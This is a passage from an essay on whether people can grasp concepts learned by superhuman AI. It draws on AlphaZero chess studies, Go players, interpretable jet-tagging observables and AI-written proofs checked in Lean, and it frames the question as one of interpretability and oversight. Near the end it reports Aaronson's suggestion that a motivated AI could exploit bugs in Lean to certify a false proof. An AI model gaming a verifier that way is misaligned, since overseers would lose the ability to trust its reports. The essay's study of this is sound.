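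If each puzzle were an independent trial, a difference this large would occur by chance only two or three times in a hundred. But the puzzles come in groups that share a player and a concept, so it is safer to count concepts. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles out of four. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which would make the gain seven times its standard error. That figure seems too small, because whole-number changes that fit these counts and add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles can't have a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 times its standard error, which still suggests an improvement but is much weaker evidence for one.

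It is harder to say what improved. No comparison group solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, so some of the gain could come from warming up, or from easier puzzles in phase 3. The researchers divided the puzzles at random, but with four per concept, one set could well be easier by chance. Schut and colleagues also say the lines may have prompted the players to look for strange, complicated moves in general. They think this matters less for players this strong, who look for such moves anyway.

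The study had only four grandmasters and no control group, presumably because world-class players have little time to spare. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines from randomly chosen positions could have shown whether the grandmasters improved because of the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues did make this comparison with the student networks. Networks that trained on a concept's puzzles learned the concept faster than ones that trained on random positions, so there was something specific to learn. But they also improved more on random positions, so part of what they learned was general, and the same may be true of the grandmasters.

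Another problem is that an answer was scored as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. A grandmaster got no credit for finding a different move that was just as strong, but could get some just by learning what sort of move AlphaZero tends to play. That is a weakness if the aim is to show that people became better at chess. It matters less for interpretability, where predicting what a model will do is valuable even if the model is wrong.

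Of the four tests of grasp, the grandmasters took only one, applying a concept to new cases. They didn't have to sort puzzles by concept or check anyone else's claims. They wrote down their thoughts and could often say what a particular move achieved, but nobody asked them to explain what the puzzles for one concept had in common. Schut and colleagues couldn't fully explain this themselves. They describe one concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. They also mapped how the new concepts relate to known ones, linking the concept behind the queen sacrifice, for instance, to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give people a rough idea of an unfamiliar concept, but many ordinary chess ideas would fit the same description.

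So the grandmasters probably gained a partial grasp of some of the concepts. That may be normal in chess, where masters recognise thousands of patterns they can't list. A partial grasp would be less satisfactory for someone overseeing a model, who may have to justify a decision to people who don't share the skill.

### What the filter leaves open

According to the abstract of the 2025 version, machine-guided discovery and teaching is "possible at the highest human level". If the gains are real, the study supports this claim and is good evidence that people can learn some machine-only concepts from a handful of worked examples, even without a name for them.

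Schut and colleagues' study doesn't show that most of AlphaZero's concepts can be taught. They set out to find teachable concepts and removed the rest before any human saw them. This filter would have excluded any concept that no learner could pick up from examples, so the study could not have found such a concept even if AlphaZero had thousands of them.

The discarded 97.6% of vectors are not evidence of alien concepts either. Many may have stood for things that early versions of AlphaZero had already learned, or may have fitted one position by coincidence and so contained nothing to learn. To find out whether any were alien, researchers would have to identify the discarded vectors that AlphaZero plays worse without, then try to teach those to people by every method they could think of. Nobody seems to have done this. The search also covered only concepts that correspond to a single direction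 with few non-zero weights, and AlphaZero may store others in a more complicated way.

The filter doesn't test whether people can learn the same concepts that a network can. The student networks had the same design as AlphaZero and had begun the same training, so they might have picked up concepts that would mean nothing to a human. But at least some of the concepts that passed the filter seem to have meant something to the grandmasters.

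The 2023 version describes a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn. The study can't show whether the difficulty lay in the concept, the player or the lesson, so it isn't clear that this was the first sign of a limit on what people can understand. No other grandmaster tried that concept, and this one had seen only four solved examples, without commentary or a chance to ask AlphaZero about the moves it had rejected. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and giving them more time. If several players still failed after that, it would be much better evidence of a limit, though perhaps only a practical one.

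They chose champions because they expected the new concepts to be barely learnable even for people who already knew nearly everything that humans know about chess. An ordinary club player would probably learn much less from the same puzzles, because only someone who can see why the queen sacrifice ought to fail will find it puzzling. Most people would need many years of chess study before they could learn one of these concepts. Similarly, if an AI company needed people to understand a model's most advanced concepts, only a few specialists in each field might be able to.

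### Go players since move 37

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for longer, and in much greater numbers. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge of the board. Players had long considered a shoulder hit that far from the edge a bad move, because it lets the opponent take a lot of territory along the side. AlphaGo's network estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about one in 10,000. It surprised Lee and the commentators.

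Schut and colleagues give AlphaGo's move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only machines have. That was a fair description in 2016, but people soon learned the concept. Professionals studied how the stone helped AlphaGo in the centre of the board, and they now play such shoulder hits themselves.

A single famous move is weak evidence about whether players learned anything more general. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to compare the quality of each move with that of the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades but rose clearly after AlphaGo appeared. Players also departed from previously recorded games more often, and their new moves were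 better than new moves had been before.

This study is in some ways stronger than the one with four grandmasters, because it covers a whole profession over several years and nobody selected the concepts in advance for being easy to teach. But it has similar weaknesses. A program again decided what counted as a good move, and there was no comparison group of professionals who continued without AI. Some of the improvement is also likely to be memory, since players can prepare an opening at home with a program and reproduce it at the board. A move that is new to the record of human games may be one that the program suggested during preparation.

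Still, players can't easily memorise much beyond the opening, because Go games soon reach positions nobody has seen before. Players who improve there must be applying something they have learned. By about 2018 strong programs were freely available, and a player could enter any position, try a move and immediately see how the program rated it and what it would play next. The chess grandmasters lacked this kind of interaction. The programs supplied moves and ratings, much as an endgame database does, and the players worked out most of the concepts themselves, without any method for extracting them from a network.

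No one knows how much people still have to learn from these programs. The best Go professionals usually lose to the strongest programs even with a two-stone head start. The gap may come from concepts that people haven't found or can't grasp, or from the programs' ability to examine thousands of positions in the time a person takes to consider a few. Win-loss records can't show which explanation is right. Researchers might learn more by turning off a program's search, so that it chooses each move from a single evaluation of the board. If it still beats professionals who have plenty of time to think, faster search can't be the reason.

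## Neural networks that classify particle jets

Unlike Go players, particle physicists can estimate how much of a machine's advantage is explained by human concepts. They train one classifier on raw data and another only on quantities they have named and can explain, then compare the two scores. If the first classifier scores higher, the difference is the part that those quantities don't explain.

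The data come from proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, or from simulations of them. Some collisions produce heavy particles, such as the W boson or the top quark, that decay almost at once into quarks. Each quark turns into a narrow spray of particles called a jet. If the heavy particle was moving fast enough, the sprays overlap and the detector records them as a single jet. Physicists want to distinguish these jets from the far more common ones that began with a light quark or a gluon (the particle that binds quarks together), a task called tagging.

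A typical jet has about 50 particles, each described by four numbers, for a total of about 200. Physicists have designed observables, each of which reduces this list to one meaningful number. The simplest is the jet's mass, which for W jets clusters around the mass of the W boson. Others measure the jet's shape. A W boson decays into two quarks and a top quark into three, so W jets tend to have two dense cores, called prongs, and top jets three, while an ordinary jet has one. An observable called N-subjettiness measures how well a jet fits a given number of prongs. Energy correlation functions serve a similar purpose by combining the energies of particles with the angles between them.

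Networks trained on raw data have outperformed small sets of these observables for years. Schwartz, who doubts that people will be able to understand advanced AI, uses jets as his example. He writes that even if people extract a few simple observables from a network, the network "always does better than these observables alone", and that the gap will only widen.

### A search through 7,545 formulas

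In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space* (2020), Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson had already tried to close such a gap. They used five million simulated jets, half of them from W bosons. One network, of a type common in image recognition, received each jet as a 32-by-32-pixel image. A simpler network received only the jet's mass and five measures of its shape, all established observables.

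A classifier's score, the AUC, is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen W jet above a randomly chosen ordinary jet. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. The classifier using the six observables scored 0.9504, and the image network scored 0.9531. The difference is small, but about nine times its margin of error.

Faucett and colleagues used the same kind of pair to compare two classifiers with each other. For classifiers $f$ and $g$, a W jet $x$ and an ordinary jet $x'$, they calculate

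$$\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)\,\big(g(x)-g(x')\big)$$

If the product is positive, the classifiers rank the two jets the same way. If $f$ gives the jets 0.8 and 0.6 while $g$ gives them 0.5 and 0.7, the product is 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04, so they rank the jets in opposite orders. The share of pairs with a positive product measures how similar the classifiers' rankings are, whether or not those rankings are correct.

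The search had three steps:

1. Collect the pairs that the image network and the six observables rank in opposite orders.
2. Go through a library of 7,545 formulas and find the one that most often ranks these pairs as the image network does.
3. Add that formula to the six observables, retrain the simpler network and compare the scores again.

Each formula in the library multiplies the momentum at several points in the jet by the angles between them, then adds up the results for every choice of points. The winner was

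$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (p_i\,p_j\,p_k\,p_l)^2\,\big(\theta_{ij}\,\theta_{ik}\,\theta_{jk}\,\theta_{il}\big)^{1/2}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the jet's momentum at point $i$ and $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between points $i$ and $j$. If a jet has only two directions, two of the points $i$, $j$ and $k$ must lie in the same direction, so one of the angles is zero and the whole product vanishes. The formula therefore detects departures from the two prongs of a W jet. Squaring the shares gives more weight to energetic particles. Specialists had overlooked this class of observables.

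On the disputed pairs, the formula agreed with the image network 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Adding it to the human set raised the score from 0.9504 to 0.9528. This one readable observable closed about 90% of the gap between the human set and the network, and the remaining difference was within the margin of error.

It is less clear that the formula captures what the network had learned. The six observables and the network ranked 97.1% of all pairs alike, and adding the formula did not change that figure. The human set had become as accurate as the network without becoming noticeably more like it. The third-best formula in the library was the number of particles in the jet, a familiar quantity that was not among the six. Adding that instead gave 0.9525, which is practically the same. Faucett and colleagues suggest that the new formula improves the description of W jets,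 that the particle count improves the description of ordinary ones, and that either is enough.

Faucett and colleagues gave a network the jet's mass, its momentum and 486 formulas at once, and it scored 0.9535, slightly more than the image network. Schwartz's "always" is therefore too strong for this case. The network used far more than a handful of observables, but a person can read each one.

The image network was still a useful guide. Starting from only mass and momentum, the search guided by the network's rankings reached 0.9528 with seven formulas. A search guided by the jets' true origins never got above 0.951. Some W jets look just like ordinary jets by chance, so a search guided by true origins concentrates on pairs that nobody could get right.

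### How large the remainder is now

Many of the best taggers are now transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Jet Classification Using High-Level Features from Anatomy of Top Jets* (Furuichi, Lim and Nojiri, 2023) compares one of them, Particle Transformer, with a network that receives only features physicists can name, such as energy correlations, the number of particles in each prong and measures of how the particles spread out. When simulated top-quark jets were blurred to the resolution of the coarser of the detector's two energy-measuring instruments, the network using named features scored 0.943 and the transformer 0.944. At a finer resolution, they scored 0.9467 and 0.9498. A 2025 follow-up, *Reweighting and Analysing Event Generator Systematics by Neural Networks on High-Level Features*, still describes the two as comparable at the coarser resolution.

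The ATLAS Collaboration (2024) found a much larger gap in *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector*, which used a more detailed simulation of one of the collider's main detectors. Fifteen observables scored 0.9374, and the best network, which was not a transformer, scored 0.9614. When both were set to catch half of the top jets, the observables let through one ordinary jet in 47 and the network let through one in 156. But the collaboration used the fifteen observables as a baseline and didn't search for better ones. Two of the five networks that received the raw particles did worse than the baseline.

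The last column of this table shows how many more pairs the readable observables rank wrongly than the network does.

| Comparison | Readable observables | Network | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| W jets, six observables (Faucett and colleagues) | 0.9504 | 0.9531 | 6% |
| W jets, seven observables (Faucett and colleagues) | 0.9528 | 0.9531 | under 1% |
| Top jets, coarser resolution (Furuichi and colleagues) | 0.943 | 0.944 | 2% |
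| Top jets, finer resolution (Furuichi and colleagues) | 0.9467 | 0.9498 | 6% |
| Top jets, fifteen observables (ATLAS Collaboration) | 0.9374 | 0.9614 | 62% |

The jets and simulations differ too much for these rows to show a trend, but the rows suggest that the size of the remainder depends heavily on how hard people have looked for observables. In *Feature Selection with Distance Correlation*, Das, Kasieczka and Shih (2022) chose ten formulas from a library of over 7,000 and matched much deeper networks on both W and top jets.

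Networks have also benefited from concepts that physicists already had. On the standard top-quark benchmark, *Economical Jet Taggers* (2025) reports a score of 0.9855 for a plain transformer and 0.9866 for one with the symmetry of special relativity built in. This is slight evidence against Schwartz's suggestion that machines may have less use for symmetries than people do.

His forecast that the gap will keep widening faces another difficulty, because tagging accuracy has a limit. Top quarks and light quarks sometimes produce identical jets, so even the best possible tagger makes mistakes. That tagger would rank each jet $x$ by the ratio $p(x \mid \text{top}) / p(x \mid \text{ordinary})$, which compares how likely each origin is to produce the jet, but nobody knows these probabilities for real jets.

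In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) got around this by training a generator, built like a language model, to produce artificial jets with known probabilities. When set to catch half of the top jets, the best taggers let through one ordinary jet in about 550, while the ideal tagger would let through one in 3,300. Taggers matched the ideal when given only a few particles per jet, but fell behind with more than five. Increasing the training data from one million to ten million jets of each kind helped little. If this is right, networks have a lot of room to improve and could far outperform human observables.

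Most of that room for improvement may be an artifact of the generator. Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, built a different kind of generator, for which the ideal tagger was less than twice as good as the best existing one. When they trained a language-model-style generator on jets from their own generator, whose true limit they knew, the limit it implied was far too high. This is good evidence against the larger estimate. However, a classifier can partly distinguish their generator's jets from the ones it imitates, so their generator may blur away some real differences between jets. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, applied the earlier method to other jets and found a much smaller gap for those from W, Z and Higgs bosons.

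So the remainder probably can't grow much in this task, at least for W jets. This is only modest evidence against Schwartz's wider forecast, because many other tasks leave more room to improve on what people can already do.

### What the remainder might be

Part of the 3% disagreement that Faucett and colleagues found may be due to chance. When Furuichi and colleagues retrained the transformer from a different random start, its outputs changed about twice as much as those of the network with named features. Two copies of the same tagger therefore disagree on some jets.

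Some of the networks' advantage over named features may come from the simulations. Taggers usually learn from simulated jets, because researchers can know for certain where a jet came from only in a simulation. But simulators rely on approximate models of how quarks turn into particles. In the work by Furuichi and colleagues, the transformer had its clearest lead in telling top jets made by one simulator, Pythia, from those made by another, Herwig. At the finer resolution, it scored 0.649, compared with 0.618 for the named features. The transformer can evidently pick up details of a simulator that the named features miss, and those details may not exist in nature.

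Furuichi and colleagues suspect that such details also help with tagging. Their evidence is that, at the coarser resolution, the transformer rejected more ordinary jets than the named features did with Pythia, but hardly more than they did with Herwig. This evidence is weak, because the AUC gap was 0.001 with both simulators and none of these differences reached three standard errors.

When the ATLAS Collaboration varied the assumptions behind its simulation, the performance of the strongest taggers generally changed the most, so part of their advantage could disappear on real data. Telling quark jets from gluon jets also depends strongly on how one models the jets, according to *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (Kuntz, Plehn and colleagues, 2026). An advantage that exists only in a simulation is not evidence that a network understands physics better than people do.

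The types of particle in a jet, a familiar concept, may account for some of the gap at finer resolution, which appears with both simulators. Only some of the detector's instruments can resolve very small clusters of particles, and those instruments respond to particular types of particle, so a network could estimate which types a jet contains. Furuichi and colleagues gave their own network no feature designed to capture particle type.

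The remaining disagreement could come from many correlations, each too weak to be worth naming. Using all 486 formulas raised agreement with the image network only from 97.1% to 97.8%. If most of the disagreement had come from leaving out one of those formulas, agreement should have risen much more.

A jet tagger may also have learned a concept that nobody has named. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) estimates which parts of a jet matter most to three taggers. Particle Transformer had learned something close to N-subjettiness, at least where that observable works well. On ordinary jets, however, the importance estimates followed an energy correlation function in a pattern with no direct counterpart in the literature. The correlations were moderate, around 0.5, and came from one method of estimating importance. To establish this pattern as a new concept, someone would have to write it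 as a formula and show that the tagger performs worse without it.

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), probes of a small Particle Transformer found mostly familiar quantities, though some were unexpectedly easier to read off than others. A linear probe recovered about 97% of the variation in jet mass. Energy correlations were easier to read off than N-subjettiness, perhaps because the transformer takes in measurements of pairs of particles. Correlations suited to two prongs were also easier to read off than those suited to three, even though the task was to find top quarks, whose jets typically have three prongs.

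### Does a matching formula count as understanding?

If the concept is the seventh observable found by Faucett and colleagues, physicists do fairly well on the four tests of grasp. They can recognise the kind of jet that gives the observable a high value, and they can apply it to any new jet. They can also check how well a simulation reproduces it by comparing one number with real data, which is much easier than checking a thousand pixels.

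The researchers' explanation of why the formula works is incomplete. They can say what it measures, but several similar formulas did almost as well, so its exact form may mean little. The standard theory doesn't help much either, because its calculations are reliable only for observables that stay the same when a particle splits into two that fly in the same direction. This formula's value changes because it squares each particle's share of the momentum. If a particle with a share of 0.4 splits evenly, the total of the squared shares falls from 0.16 to 0.08. The best formula that stays the same under such splits ranked 5,531st in the search and didn't close the performance gap.

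Understanding the observable is also different from understanding the image network. The seven observables feed into a second neural network with three layers of 300 units, and seven interacting inputs are more than people could relate at once in Halford's experiments. The second network also ranks about 3% of pairs differently from the image network. A physicist who used the seven observables to explain why the image network accepted a particular jet might give a reason unrelated to that network's calculation.

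This may not matter for physics. Faucett and colleagues argue that methods used to make claims about nature "should be understandable to human physicists", and a physicist who wants to find W bosons can use the seven observables instead of the image network. But someone overseeing a language model usually has no substitute that is as capable and easier to understand, and needs to know what the model itself will do.

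## Mathematicians reading proofs written by AI

In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved several statements that mathematicians and computer scientists had failed to prove for decades. We can use these proofs to test premise 3, the forecast that models far beyond human ability will rely on concepts far from any human concept. If the models found the proofs by using such concepts, the experts should have trouble following them even with every step written out.

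Mathematicians could not tell whether Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture was wrong or just too hard to follow. The best-known AI proofs mostly avoid this problem because a computer has checked a version of them in Lean. A reader who can't follow one of these proofs is therefore failing to understand a valid argument.

### A hypothesis about switches

3-SAT is the problem of setting a row of switches to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and it is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. Ten switches have about a thousand possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), that the number of steps any method needs also grows exponentially in the worst case. More exactly, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm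 for $n$ switches needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. Nobody had proved ETH, but researchers used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

On 26 October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations that their models had found. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the main part of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

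$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n\,/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The $O$ hides a constant factor. The fraction $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the exponent eventually falls below $cn$, however small $c$ is.

Anthropic's algorithm achieves this by repeating a small saving, as *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains. The puzzle can be pictured as a network, with a node for every switch and every rule, and an edge between each rule and each switch it names. Each edge carries one bit, the position of its switch. Trying every combination of $B$ bits takes $2^B$ steps, which is an exponent of 1 per bit. The algorithm works in levels, each of which squares the number of nodes the algorithm can handle and lowers the exponent per bit by a constant factor.

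The square root in the formula multiplies the exponent per bit by about 0.71 at each level. Suppose the first level has 16 nodes and saves nothing, so its exponent is 1. The next three levels have 256, 65,536 and about four billion nodes, and their exponents are 0.71, 0.5 and 0.35. With enough levels the exponent drops below any fixed positive number, which contradicts ETH.

The real algorithms have such large overheads that they are useless in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches and rules. The observable universe has about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. But ETH is still false, because it is a claim about how the running time grows as puzzles get larger.

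In the Chinese news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, Impagliazzo tells 许 (2026) that the first version of the proof OpenAI sent to outside experts was completely unreadable. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT therefore worked on a clearer version before OpenAI published anything. The team still plans to write a fully human-readable proof and to hold an online review meeting by the end of 2026 and an in-person one in 2027.

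Shiva Kintali posted a simpler proof on the day of the announcement. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reproduces its abstract, according to which the proof combines "sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement, and rational interpolation". At least sparsification was familiar, since Impagliazzo and Paturi had developed it themselves, with Francis Zane, to replace one puzzle with many that have few rules per switch. Ryan O'Donnell posted another simplified proof within two days, and Fortnow recommends starting with it.

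A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages. In a statement quoted by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they write that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own, but that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out approaches. Since they had help from an AI that may understand the subject better than they do, their month is a poor guide to how long people would need alone.

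People seem to have understood this proof well. Szeider worked out something about OpenAI's algorithm that OpenAI's paper doesn't state. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* points out that the result also disproves another published conjecture, which neither company had mentioned. Mazor and Pass could explain in their own way why ETH fails. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) began repairing the hundreds or thousands of results that had assumed ETH, basing them instead on a weaker hypothesis from 1990. Their work is useful but is weaker evidence of understanding, because it requires knowing only that ETH is false, not why it is false.

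### One influential bit

In early November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, found by its research software and an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed the conjecture in 2009 to learn when quantum computers can beat ordinary ones.

*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) explains the conjecture and why Aaronson wanted it proved. When a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits after reading only a few of them, the probability that it answers yes is a polynomial in the bits, with degree at most twice the number of reads. According to the conjecture, if this probability varies appreciably between strings, at least one bit has a substantial influence, meaning that flipping that bit alone tends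 to change the probability. The minimum size of that influence depends on the degree and not on the length of the string.

The average of a billion bits is not a counterexample, even though its degree is only 1 and no single bit matters much. When the bits are random, their average is nearly always very close to one half, so it doesn't vary enough to qualify.

An ordinary computer can use this fact to imitate the quantum one. It reads the most influential bit, puts its value into the polynomial, reads the most influential bit of what is left, and so on. Once no influential bit remains, the probability is nearly constant, so the computer can estimate how the quantum computer would answer. It reads more bits than the quantum computer, but not exponentially more. Aaronson and Ambainis worked out this procedure in 2009 but could not prove that an influential bit always exists. The AI proved that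 one does, and that its influence is at least about $1/d^6$ for a polynomial of degree $d$.

The proof has a Lean certificate. By 8 November human experts had also gone through and understood it, and Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had written an exposition. The startup had told Aaronson about the proof several weeks earlier, so the experts may have needed weeks rather than days. That is still very quick for a problem that some people had organised their whole research programmes around.

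Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, and wrote that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. The four people who wrote the exposition had previously proved a special case, according to InternetUA's *ШІ за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026). The difference between them and Aaronson is more likely to be recent time spent on the subject than ability, as with the astronomers who knew less about gravitational waves than the sociologist Harry Collins did.

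### "Alien craziness"

OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns problems where finding the best answer takes too long, so people settle for a good one. One such problem is to split the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. The best fast method known guarantees about 88% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more, unless a large class of apparently hard problems can be solved quickly.

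The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written by her husband, includes the messages she sent him on the evening of the release. She said that the paper might have been "written by someone who's on psychedelics" and that nobody could read it without an AI's help. The proof introduces a new code. In this field, a code writes a value as a long string of bits so that reading a few of them can reveal errors. The new code was "some alien craziness" with a complicated recursive construction, unlike the "long code" and "short code" that specialists already had.

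Moshkovitz's reaction is the clearest report of an expert being unable to follow one of these proofs. Most of her complaints are about the writing, which would have made even a simple idea hard to follow. Citations were irrelevant, the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why it applied, and the claims about one component were scattered throughout the text. When she asked OpenAI's model Astra to state those claims properly, it collected them.

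Her remark about the code, by contrast, concerns a concept. The code may well have been a machine-only concept on the day of the release, but it was not an alien one, since within an evening she had recognised it as a code, seen that it was recursive, and compared it with the two codes she knew. She also suspected that there might be a proof using a more natural code, in which case the strange one would be one of several routes to the theorem. She expected to learn a lot "from the aliens", though an evening is far too short to tell whether she will.

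### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula predicts about 78,627 primes up to a million, and the true number is 78,498. The error is about 129, which is less than the square root of a million, 1,000. The hypothesis implies that for all larger numbers too, the error never gets much bigger than the square root.

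On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as a four-page note and a Lean library, with no paper. The library had about 17 million lines. Alpöge said there was no paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). A mathematician who read twenty pages every working day would need about fifty years to read that many.

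In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean's main library certified the proof after a day of checking. They confirmed four things, none of which concerns why the hypothesis is true: the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs accept every step.

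*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the number theorist Michael Rubinstein, was one of the first published attempts to explain the proof. Rubinstein wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, and the draft grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 pages a day later. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces it to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. A reader can therefore learn the top level of the argument in familiar terms but still has to rely on the code for much of the rest. A shortened version of the Lean proof followed on 25 November, which suggests that at least some of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary.

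Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves, and that they won't be satisfied until they have. This is a severe practical limit. Nobody has a short, well-written version of the proof, so we don't know whether it also contains any concept that people would find hard even in that form. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so he presumably understands the overall strategy. His difficulty in writing it down may come more from the argument's length than from its strangeness.

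### Certainty without understanding

Mathematicians met a smaller case of this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston attributed the resulting controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding", and thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners took a similar position in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

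Thurston's essay also suggests what the certificate leaves out. He listed many ways mathematicians think about a derivative, such as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and what a function looks like under a more and more powerful microscope. These all lead to the same formal definition, which is all a computer needs. A person who has only the definition will be slow to see where derivatives are useful, much like the novices who could recite conservation of energy but didn't think to use it.

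Knowing that a result is true is still very useful. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof covers that form, so programmers can now rely on Miller's test without reading the proof. A proof can also be readable and still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written by hand. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

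A Lean certificate can be wrong too. Aaronson mentions that past bugs in Lean let people prove that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs to "prove" something false. That is why the communities ran independent checkers. When he wrote, several AI results had needed a retraction, but none of those had a Lean certificate.

This matters for premise 4, that interpretability works only if some human grasps the concepts the model uses. Lean lets people pass a version of the checking test without passing the other three, since they can confirm that a claim is true without knowing why. If overseers could do the same for claims about an AI model, they might not need to understand its concepts. The hardest of the four checks would be the first, confirming that the code states the intended claim. Experts could do this for the Riemann hypothesis because mathematicians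 had agreed on an exact definition long ago, but nobody has an exact definition of "this model will not deceive its users". If overseers chose the wrong formula, a proof of it would not show that the model won't deceive its users.

Matthew Carter, in his essay for Asimov Press, describes a broader version of the gap between having a result and understanding it, which he calls the "legibility problem". He writes that people can't deploy a discovery they can't interpret. Miller's test is a counterexample, and so is metformin, a diabetes drug Carter himself discusses, which doctors have prescribed for decades without fully knowing how it works. Carter replies that metformin came out of a long chain of human experiments, so people had reasons to trust it that didn't depend on the mechanism. Lean now provides such reasons in mathematics, but there is no equivalent for a new drug or a new theory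 of ageing, which someone still has to test in trials.

Carter also fears that useful discoveries will be lost in AI output that nobody has time to read. He proposes a "translation layer", software that explains AI findings to people. Moshkovitz and Rubinstein were already using AI models in this way. Such translation works better in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a reader who doubts an explanation can check it in Lean. Someone who asks a model to explain its own activations can't check the answer that way.

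### Which proofs people read

Experts explained the ETH refutation and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within weeks, but these two cases aren't representative of AI proofs. Both problems were famous, and each had specialists ready to set aside their other work. Readers also tend to start with the proofs that look readable, and they usually don't publish attempts they abandon. The day after OpenAI released its 372 results, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet. Some may still have no reader and contain far stranger ideas than the new code for unique games.

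Reading all 372 results would take a large but feasible amount of work. If each took four experts three weeks, which may be about what the Aaronson-Ambainis exposition took, the total would be roughly 90 working years, and mathematics has many thousands of researchers. But few of them specialize in any one problem, proofs like Alpöge's would take far longer, and new proofs keep arriving. On 23 November, three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and then OpenAI released separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The two proofs give different bounds (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), so specialists may have two arguments to understand. Aaronson had already wondered, after his own conjecture was settled, when, "if ever", people would have time to take it all in.

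People also edited some of the proofs before publication, so how quickly people understood the published versions is weak evidence of how hard the original output was to understand. Impagliazzo's group made OpenAI's ETH paper clearer, and Anthropic's researchers worked with Claude on the presentation of theirs. Even after this editing, the preprint site that hosts Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels it as primarily AI-generated text of which humans understand "some parts".

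A more basic reason for caution is that the models learned mathematics from people. Anthropic's ETH paper cites 92 earlier works. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. People also chose the problems and stated them in human terms. A model that learned mathematics without human books, as AlphaZero learned chess without human games, might develop concepts that are much harder to follow, but none of these results came from such a model.

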